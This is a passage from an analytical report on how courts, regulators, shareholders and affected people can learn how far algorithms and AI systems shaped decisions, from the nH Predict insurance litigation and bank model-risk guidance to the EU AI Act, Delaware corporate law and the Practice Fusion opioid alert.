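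Even the right documents will need interpretation. If they show that coverage usually ended within a day of the predicted date, staff may have followed the tool, as the plaintiffs argue, but the dates would also match if staff ignored the tool and its forecasts were accurate. A better test would look only at patients whose own doctors had asked for a much longer stay. If their coverage still ended close to the predicted date, independent clinical judgment would be a less convincing explanation.

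The order also shows that someone who suspects an organisation of secretly using software needs some evidence of that use before a court will order the organisation to produce more, and much of that evidence is in the organisation's own files. UnitedHealth submitted a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so Elkins refused to order the production of any documents about those facilities. She may well have been right on the facts.

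The plaintiffs did better on how far back the documents had to go. UnitedHealth objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it started using the tool. Elkins rejected the objection because nobody can tell what changed without knowing how the company handled claims before it used the tool.

### Where the case stands

The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply. In May the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave it longer, and the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset the rest of the timetable. The plaintiffs now have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

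These dates may already have changed. Over the summer the parties fought over the plaintiffs' argument that they overpaid for their insurance, because a policy under which software decides claims is worth less than one under which physicians do. The plaintiffs asked for the pricing documents that UnitedHealth files with Medicare, and UnitedHealth responded with a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs accused the company of withholding its response to their request until they agreed to the new defence. According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, and told both sides to propose new dates for the other deadlines.

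Nearly three years after the first complaint, the court has not certified a class or ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. Five of the eight plaintiffs named in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) are now estates or people acting for them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* that the discovery materials will not be publicly available, though some could emerge at a trial. For now, the plaintiffs and their lawyers get this information, but other patients with the same insurer do not.

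### How many denials were wrong?

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials. If these figures are correct, patients appeal 200 of them and win 180 of those appeals. The other 99,800 denials stand without an appeal, whether or not they were right.

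It is tempting to apply the 90% to the rest and conclude that about 90,000 of the denials were wrong. But people do not appeal at random. A patient is more likely to appeal if her doctor thinks the denial is absurd, or if she has a daughter who can spend a week on the paperwork. The same 200 appeals are compatible with very different numbers of mistakes, even if every appeal reaches the right answer:

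| Share of all denials that were wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appealed | Rightly denied patients who appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 of 90,000 (0.2%) | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) |
| 50% | 180 of 50,000 (0.36%) | 20 of 50,000 (0.04%) |
| 10% | 180 of 10,000 (1.8%) | 20 of 90,000 (0.02%) |

In the first row, patients appeal at the same rate whether or not the denial was wrong. In the last row, wrongly denied patients are 81 times as likely to appeal as correctly denied patients. That seems like a lot, so a 90% success rate is at least some reason to worry about the denials that nobody appealed, though we can't tell from it how many of them were wrong.

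The outcome of an appeal also doesn't reliably show whether the original denial was a mistake. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, suggests that an insurer may prefer to concede. If it upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals can afford to concede nearly all of them, including some it might have won.

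HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. The reversal rate was 97% for appealed denials that naviHealth had issued.

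An appeal rate of 18% is 90 times the rate alleged in the lawsuit. At the inspector general's rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 18,000 appeals and 17,100 reversals, and 82,000 denials would go unappealed. That is a much better record of correction than the lawsuit alleges, but still a poor one if many of the 82,000 were wrong. The high reversal rate made the inspector general concerned about the denials that went unchallenged. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the investigators had ignored well-documented variation in the cost and quality of post-acute care, according to Patrick Connole.

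The inspector general's figures cannot settle the argument about nH Predict. They cover requests to enter a facility, whereas the lawsuit is largely about insurers ending stays already under way. Reversal rates also vary widely with the kind of care, and KFF gives 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the period in the review. If that is true, naviHealth's denials were overturned on appeal just as often without the software, and the fault may lie more in how naviHealth reviewed claims than in what the tool predicted.

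Finding the real error rate would require an independent medical review of a random sample of denials. The plaintiffs could probably attempt one with the 300 patients in the order. But the remaining claims do not require anyone to establish how many denials were medically wrong, so the case could end without anyone proving or disproving the 90% figure.

### Why other courts reached different answers

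The *Lokken* plaintiffs have an advantage because the company that built the software is a defendant. Eric Loomis, whose judge cited a secret COMPAS score at sentencing, was in a dispute with the state of Wisconsin, and the company that held the formula was not a party.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument that keeping the formula behind his risk scores secret had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The court reasoned that he had seen his scores and could check the information behind them, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It left the formula secret but barred judges in future cases from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each report to carry a written warning that the developer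 has kept the weighting of the factors secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority defendants.

Checking the inputs protects a defendant only against mistakes in the inputs. If the formula gave too much weight to age, Loomis could confirm that it had his age right and still receive an inflated score. The warning has a similar weakness, since a judge who reads it learns that the score may be unreliable but cannot tell how unreliable. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

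Teachers in Houston got further with a due process argument a year later. Their school district could dismiss them for low ratings from EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates a teacher's effect on students' test scores. SAS kept its method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district had also told teachers that correcting one person's data would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change their colleagues' scores.

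The federal judge let this claim go to trial. If a public employer makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the employer's policy and leave SAS's trade secrets alone. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them. The teachers never obtained an explanation of their scores, but they may have preferred this outcome, since an explanation would not have protected their jobs.

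In Europe, a woman known in court papers as CK had a stronger right to information. A mobile phone company refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act, and a further dispute reached the EU Court of Justice.

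The court ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs her interests against the company's. National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

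Loomis's case led to a warning for later defendants, the Houston teachers got the scores removed from dismissal decisions, and CK got a right to an explanation she could use. The outcomes differed partly because CK could rely on a statute written for her situation, while the two American claims depended on general guarantees of fair procedure. The courts also differed over how much each decision had depended on the software. The Wisconsin judges believed that Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job because of a score that nobody in the district could check.

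Under European law, the right to an explanation depends partly on how much a decision relied on automation. The GDPR guarantees an explanation for decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice softened that condition in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision when another company draws strongly on it.

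An organisation can therefore weaken a demand for disclosure by having a person make the final decision. This may be an honest safeguard, and UnitedHealth says its physicians provide one. But the claimant then has to prove that the person relied on the software, which is the fact she is least able to observe. The *Lokken* order may therefore be more useful to other claimants than its denial of the source code suggests, because it treats pay, training, internal oversight and staff identities as evidence of how much the software influenced the people who signed the decisions.

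### People who never reach a court

Most people who receive an unwelcome decision don't sue, so they depend on whatever the organisation chooses or is required to publish. Canada publishes more than most governments. Its immigration department, which uses an automated system to sort visitor visa applications, has released a formal impact assessment and an outside review of the model. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration.

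According to the assessment, the system sorts applications by complexity and can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only officers can refuse an applicant. The department does not tell officers the triage rules or the system's analysis. The model is a decision tree, a series of explicit conditions that a person can follow. Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The system is a good one by the usual standards of the debate about opacity.

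The applicants on Reddit did not seem to understand it any better. One described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and who reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. The refusal letter said that his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his trip. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Users in similar discussions drew on each other's successes and failures to advise applicants to prove that they owned property or to attach a letter from an employer.

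Das and colleagues conclude that the department's transparency does not extend to the people it makes decisions about. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, and the assessment gives little detail about which features the model uses or how the sorting affects an application. It mentions bias tests and audit trails, but repeatedly says that many of these materials are not public. A refused applicant would learn almost nothing from it about her own case, though an auditor might learn something.

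The study provides less information about algorithms than its subject suggests. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and only about 5% of the posts (roughly 160) fell into the groups that the researchers linked specifically to visitor visas. Few applicants described dealing with an algorithm. If the department's account is accurate, a human officer refused the man with the layover without seeing the model's analysis, so his complaint is about a vague letter from a person.

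The system may have more effect on waiting times, since its purpose is to sort applications for processing. Applicants compared official estimates of the wait, which had grown from about 210 days to more than 390. One woman was trying to bring her parents to Canada before she gave birth. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it only sorts applications and makes positive decisions. But a delay can make someone miss a birth or a job offer, and that person has no refusal to challenge.

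The man with the layover needed to know whether more money would have changed the decision, and if so, how much. In CK's case, the EU court thought a similar answer might satisfy the GDPR. A full description of the decision tree would not have told him this, because the tree did not contain the officer's reasons for refusing him.

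## What can regulators and shareholders find out?

Unlike a refused visa applicant, who has only the refusal letter, a bank examiner can ask for the model, the test results and a meeting with the people who ran the tests. She doesn't have to sue the bank or suspect it of anything first. American supervisors have reviewed banks' statistical models for decades, so banking is a good place to see how much a reviewer with legal powers and regular access can learn.

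### How examiners review a bank's models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Model risk is the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on complex models that underestimated correlations under extreme market stress, and too few people inside the banks challenged them.

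Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which applicants for personal loans will default. Under SR 11-7, the bank should list the model in an inventory, with enough information to show what it is for and how well it works. Without the inventory, an examiner might not know the model exists and so could not ask about it.

The bank should also have the model validated by people with some independence from its developers and users. Validators check whether the design makes sense, whether the model still works as conditions change, and whether its predictions match what happened. If the model predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 7% did, the validators have to find out why.

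SR 11-7 also introduced "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get changes made. They need the right incentives and enough technical competence and influence. An analyst who notices the 7% but reports to the head of lending, whose bonus depends on the number of loans, probably can't provide effective challenge. In Bovens's terms, it puts the questioning step of accountability inside the bank, where the examiner can then read the questions and answers. It also reduces the expertise gap, because the bank has to hire people who understand its models.

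In the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the agencies told banks to track overrides, in which someone ignores, alters or reverses a model's output, and to analyse how those decisions turned out. An override log is the closest thing in the guidance to a record of a model's part in individual decisions, but it covers only disagreement. When a loan officer follows the model, the log cannot show whether he read the file and agreed or never opened it. An examiner who saw only two overrides in a thousand decisions would have reason to ask him whether he had read the files.

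### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies kept validation, monitoring and effective challenge but softened what they expect of banks. They describe a model inventory as common industry practice, whereas in 2011 they said banks should keep one. They also say the quality of validation depends on its rigour and not on how the bank organises its risk management, which gives a bank more freedom over where it places its validators. The section on monitoring does not mention overrides.

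The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. An examiner who finds that nobody validated the loan model would need to connect that failure to a violation or an unsafe practice before acting.

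In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers the bank's default model. But if the bank also uses a large language model to summarise each applicant's bank statements, the guidance does not cover that system, even though the loan officer reads the summary and the default score on the same screen. A summary that leaves out a steady second income could change his decision as much as a wrong score would.

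The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites supervisory experience, feedback from banks and recent advances in modelling as reasons for the agencies' wider revision, and stresses that a practice suited to one bank may not suit another. The OCC had already clarified that its guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some banks, or their examiners, had been applying SR 11-7 too rigidly.

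The American Banker article accepts part of the case for the exclusion. It argues that SR 11-7 suited predictable statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to large language models was slowing careful deployment. But it objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges these systems, and the bank will have to work out for itself what a good answer is. The problem is worse with agents, because one agent's output can become the next one's input, and there may be no single owner accountable for the result.

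This criticism is persuasive, and the agencies' reason for the exclusion doesn't apply to everything they excluded. Some of SR 11-7 does fit generative AI badly. Validators can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but they will find it harder to define the correct summary of a bank statement, and the vendor may change the underlying model before they finish testing it. A bank can still keep a list of its generative systems, name an owner for each, and give a competent person the authority to object. The agencies write in the same footnote that a bank's existing governance should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance, but they leave the bank to decide what those controls are.

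### Has the promised request for information appeared?

When the agencies announced the revision, they said they would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request would impose no duties, but it would invite banks, vendors and critics to submit evidence for the public record. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described the request as still planned.

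The request for information does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reviewed the regulatory background on 16 November. The law firm's review covered the April guidance, a September framework from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors and a new OCC framework, but no request for information. Two other requests could be mistaken for the missing one. The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC (2021) asked about financial institutions' use of AI. The FDIC has also asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but that request concerns technology risks in general.

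By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening, according to unnamed sources cited by CNA. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October federal regulators also wanted to know whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that state examiners could still require a bank that claims to use no AI to produce its software and vendor inventories, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update.

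### The OCC's framework for generative AI

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the agencies left out of SR 26-2. Under an executive order of October 2026, federal agencies now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the term does not imply that a system is more intelligent than a person.

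The OCC (2026) tells examiners to base their scrutiny of an AI system on the possible consequences of failure, its autonomy and the degree of human oversight, more than on its technical sophistication. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners can sort uses into four tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions fall in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

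Explainability is one of the factors behind the tiers. Examiners can consider whether a bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for an adverse action notice, in which an American lender must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the refusal. This test is more useful than asking whether a model is explainable in general, because it specifies who needs the explanation and what for.

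The OCC also wants human oversight to be more than a formality. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* explains that the reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system does. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight. An examiner could check for this in the log. If one employee approved 400 recommendations in an hour, he spent an average of nine seconds on each, and the bank would struggle to argue that he had assessed them.

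The examiner needs a log with times and names to do that calculation. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to keep enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. Those records would cover an agent that moved money, but might not cover the bank-statement summary, because the system took no action and the loan officer made the decision. The framework doesn't require a bank to keep either record. The OCC has created no new requirements or expectations, and doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

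Two other developments may limit what examiners can do with their findings. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked regulators to withdraw policies that raise the bar for criticising banks. The agencies have also proposed looser guidance on how banks manage outside suppliers. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the proposal would let a bank accept some remaining risk where it has few alternatives, and non-compliance would not by itself lead to supervisory action. The agencies think banks have applied the existing guidance too broadly, which may be true for suppliers such as office cleaners. But many banks depend on vendors for AI, and a bank that asks its vendor fewer questions will have less information to give an examiner.

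Even so, an American bank examiner can find out far more than the families in the nH Predict case could before they sued. She can see tests, contracts, complaints and policies, and can question staff. But she usually studies a system across thousands of decisions, and has no routine way of learning how much it influenced any one of them. The public learns little from her work, because federal rules keep most examination findings confidential, even from the bank's shareholders.

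### What the EU AI Act would add

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make many of these practices legal duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

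Suppose a loan officer at a European bank sees a poor score from a high-risk credit model and refuses a woman's application. Each set of duties would tell an authority something different about that refusal:

| Articles | The duty | What an authority could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 26 | The developer builds in automatic logs, and the bank keeps those it controls for at least six months | When the system ran, and perhaps what score it gave |
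| 13 | The developer gives the bank instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and known risks | Which weaknesses the bank knew about, or should have |
| 14 and 26 | The developer designs the system for human oversight, and the bank assigns competent, trained people with authority to oversee it | Who could have overridden the score, and what training they had |
| 86 | The bank explains the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person who asks | The bank's own account of how much the score mattered |

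Authorities can also demand the developer's technical documentation and data. They can ask for source code only if other evidence has proved insufficient and they need the code to judge whether the system complies with the law.

The duties on human oversight come closest to addressing undisclosed influence. Under Article 14, a developer must design the system so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to follow it. An authority can check that a bank trained its loan officer and let him disagree with the system, but it cannot tell from his training certificate whether he thought about a particular application.

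The logs may not show how the officer used the score either. The Act specifies detailed minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must show who verified each result. A credit model's logs must record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, so a developer could comply with a log that records the score but not whether the officer opened it, changed his mind or had already decided. The bank can also delete the log after six months unless another law requires it to keep it longer, so a woman who complains after eight months may find that it no longer exists.

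Article 86 is the most promising of these provisions because it addresses the role software played. The GDPR's right to an explanation depends on how far a decision was automated, whereas Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. But the bank writes the explanation, and if nobody recorded how the officer used the score, the bank must rely on his memory. He may honestly believe he would have refused her anyway.

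A developer can also argue that a system on the high-risk list does not belong there. The Act allows this for certain limited tasks, such as preparatory work, if the system poses no significant risk, which includes not materially influencing decisions. Systems that profile people don't qualify, so the exception would not help the maker of a typical credit model. For some other products, the developer is the first to judge how much its software influences decisions, and an authority learns whether that judgment was right only if it investigates.

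None of this can help the woman yet, because the duties for the listed uses, including credit scoring, have been postponed. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU's Omnibus law moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. That is a reasonable reason to delay detailed design rules, but a weaker one to delay a simple duty to keep logs.

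The list of high-risk uses also concerns harm to individuals. It does not include a board's decision to buy a company or close a factory, however much the directors relied on AI. Shareholders who want to question such a decision have to use company law.

### What directors must explain to shareholders

More than half of America's large listed companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law often determines what their shareholders can find out. Its courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that a decision was in the company's interest. A shareholder who wants a judge to examine a decision's merits must first rebut the presumption with facts. The rule protects directors who take sensible risks that turn out badly. Without it, any failed investment could lead to a trial, and boards would avoid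 risks that shareholders want them to take.

Directors have to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for gross negligence because they approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation. Delaware then changed its law to let companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Shareholders seeking damages from directors therefore usually have to show disloyalty or bad faith.

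Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from company officers and on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute refers to a "person" with expert competence, and an AI system is not a person, so directors who consult a chatbot themselves probably could not claim the same protection. This may not come up often, because an officer will usually turn the system's answer into a report and present it under her own name.

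Besides making decisions, directors must oversee the company, a duty named after the 1996 case *In re Caremark*. The Delaware Supreme Court later held that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore the information it produces. Such claims rarely succeed, since the shareholder has to show bad faith. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let one proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholder had obtained company records, which contained no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety.

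A shareholder could bring a similar suit if a health insurer's directors never asked about software that helps decide thousands of claims. Minutes that don't mention the software would support her argument that the directors never discussed it. But minutes that don't mention AI are much less useful to a shareholder who suspects that the directors relied on it too heavily, since the minutes would look the same if nobody had used it.

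### A board decision with an unrecorded recommendation

Suppose the insurer's finance director asks an AI system to compare three possible acquisitions, and it recommends a chain of nursing homes. She finds its argument convincing, rewrites it as twelve slides, and does not mention the system. The directors discuss the slides for an hour and approve the purchase for $2 billion. Their minutes record the discussion and the vote. Two years later the company writes off $900 million, and an investor wants to know why the board agreed.

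The shareholder can demand company records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. She needs a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement, and some credible basis for suspecting it, which the loss alone does not provide. Suppose a former employee has told a newspaper that executives ignored warnings about the nursing homes, and a judge decides that this is enough.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the set of records the investor can inspect. The amended law lists them, and they are mainly formal ones such as the board's minutes, the materials it received for its decisions, financial statements and the directors' independence questionnaires. The investor would receive the minutes and the twelve slides. She could see whether the price was high and whether anyone raised the warnings, but she would see no sign that the recommendation came from software.

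The exchange between the finance director and the AI system might still be on the company's servers. To get it, the investor would have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that this specific record was necessary and essential to her purpose. She can hardly do that for a record she does not know exists. Delaware also lets a court order a substitute when a company has no minutes, but this company has proper minutes.

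Before the amendment, Delaware courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when formal records were inadequate. Supporters of the change argued, with some justification, that demands for emails had become a costly form of discovery before any lawsuit was filed. Even the old law would not have helped this investor much, because the minutes looked complete and she had no reason to ask about AI.

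She could sue the directors instead. But she would normally have to plead specific facts before she could question anyone under oath, and she can point only to a bad investment, an hour's discussion and a newspaper report. A court would probably dismiss the case under the business judgment rule. The directors could also say truthfully that they relied on a report from their finance director.

Suppose instead that the slides had included this sentence: "An AI system compared the three companies and ranked this one first; we have not checked its assumptions." The directors might have asked for a check before they voted. If they had voted without one, the investor could use the sentence, which she would have received with the slides, to argue that they were careless, although she might still be unable to recover damages.

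An honest record could therefore help the investor more than it helps the finance director, which gives her some reason to leave the sentence out. But if she had checked the assumptions and told the board so, the same slides would be good evidence that the directors had informed themselves, which gives her some reason to keep an honest record.

### False claims about AI

Investors can also rely on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. Its cases over AI have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated their use of it, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had made false claims about AI. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely told clients it used their data in AI-driven investment predictions.

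In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, but people helped with most orders. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand.

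In these cases, a company credited software with work that people were doing, or that nobody was doing. The insurer's finance director did the reverse and presented the software's work as her own. Securities law is much less likely to cover that. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence can support a claim under the main provision against misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The insurer has probably not misled investors about AI if it tells them only that its board approved the acquisition, but it might have if it adds that its finance team chose the target through its own independent analysis.

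An omitted recommendation is harder to detect than a false claim about AI because it leaves nothing public to check. A false claim is public, so customers, employees and rivals can compare it with the product.

### What shareholders have asked for, and what companies publish

Some shareholders have tried to get more information by putting proposals to a vote. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. About 37.5% of votes supported the proposal. A similar proposal at Netflix, which also asked about the board's oversight of AI, won about 43%. At Microsoft in December 2024, about 36% of votes supported a report on the risks in how the company obtains data to train AI.

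These proposals all failed, and they would have been advisory even if they had passed. Still, more than a third of the votes is a lot of support for something management opposes, and a board that ignores it may annoy some of its largest investors. Such votes may become rarer, because in November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that, for the season then starting, they would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot, which made it easier to leave one off.

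Companies are writing much more about AI in their annual reports. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Many of the risks concern reputation, cybersecurity and regulation. The accounting firm EY reviewed Fortune 100 companies in 2025 and found that 48% mentioned AI risk in describing what their boards oversee, up from 16% a year earlier.

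An investor can learn from these disclosures that a company uses AI and worries about it, and perhaps which committee is responsible, but not whether AI influenced the purchase of the nursing homes. A warning that "AI systems may produce inaccurate results" applies equally to every decision the company makes, including those made without AI. The figures count companies that mention the subject, so they could reach 100% without revealing anything about any individual decision. Investors would have learned more about company policy from the reports that the AFL-CIO requested, but probably no more about particular decisions.

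In a footnote to its framework for examiners, the OCC discloses that it prepared the document "with the assistance of SI" and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. A reader cannot tell from this general statement whether the software corrected the grammar or proposed the sixteen components, or whether the reviewer changed anything important.

Publishing an account of AI's part in every decision would be impractical for a company and would reveal a good deal to its rivals. For major decisions, the company could instead add a sentence to the board papers on what the system recommended and who checked it. This would take very little effort, the directors could ask about it before they voted, and an investor with a proper purpose could obtain the information under Section 220 even after the 2025 amendment.

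## How can software steer a clinician without anyone noticing?

A doctor may follow a prompt on her screen without knowing who designed it or why. From 2016 to 2019, a health-record system used across the United States displayed a pain alert that an opioid manufacturer had paid for and helped design.

### How an opioid manufacturer came to design a pain alert

The system belonged to Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave it to doctors' offices for free. The company made money partly by creating clinical decision support alerts that drug manufacturers paid for. In January 2020 it admitted that one of these deals involved illegal kickbacks, and it accepted as true the Department of Justice's detailed account of the deal, *Statement of Facts* (2020).

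The court papers call the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X". The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reported that unnamed sources had told Reuters the company was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and that the details matched a study Purdue and Practice Fusion had announced publicly. Later that year, Purdue pleaded guilty to federal charges that covered its payments to Practice Fusion.

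Practice Fusion and the opioid manufacturer began talking in autumn 2013. They discussed a tool to help doctors check whether a patient had a history of substance abuse, but didn't pursue it. By March 2015 a Practice Fusion sales representative was telling colleagues that the average dose of the manufacturer's leading opioid was falling because doctors had become hesitant. The manufacturer sold extended-release opioids, which act over many hours. Practice Fusion proposed an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and those on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the manufacturer.

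A Practice Fusion salesman estimated that the alert would bring the manufacturer 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. He told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the manufacturer in person. The proposal included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a legitimate medical project.

The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. The manufacturer agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data. The contract stated that the project would follow evidence-based guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe the manufacturer's products, so an outsider who read only the contract would have been reassured.

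The manufacturer's director of e-marketing and the Practice Fusion salesman reviewed drafts of the alert and suggested changes meant to increase prescriptions. For example, the marketing director wanted a box doctors could tick to show they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved adding these drugs to the treatment options.

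Two weeks after the contract took effect, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidelines advising doctors to prefer other treatments to opioids for chronic pain, and to start with immediate-release opioids if a patient needed them. Staff at both companies who worked on the alert read the guidelines but did not include the recommendations in it.

### What doctors saw

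The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and worked in three stages:

- It prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten.
- If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
- If the patient had scored four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it told the doctor to make a follow-up plan.

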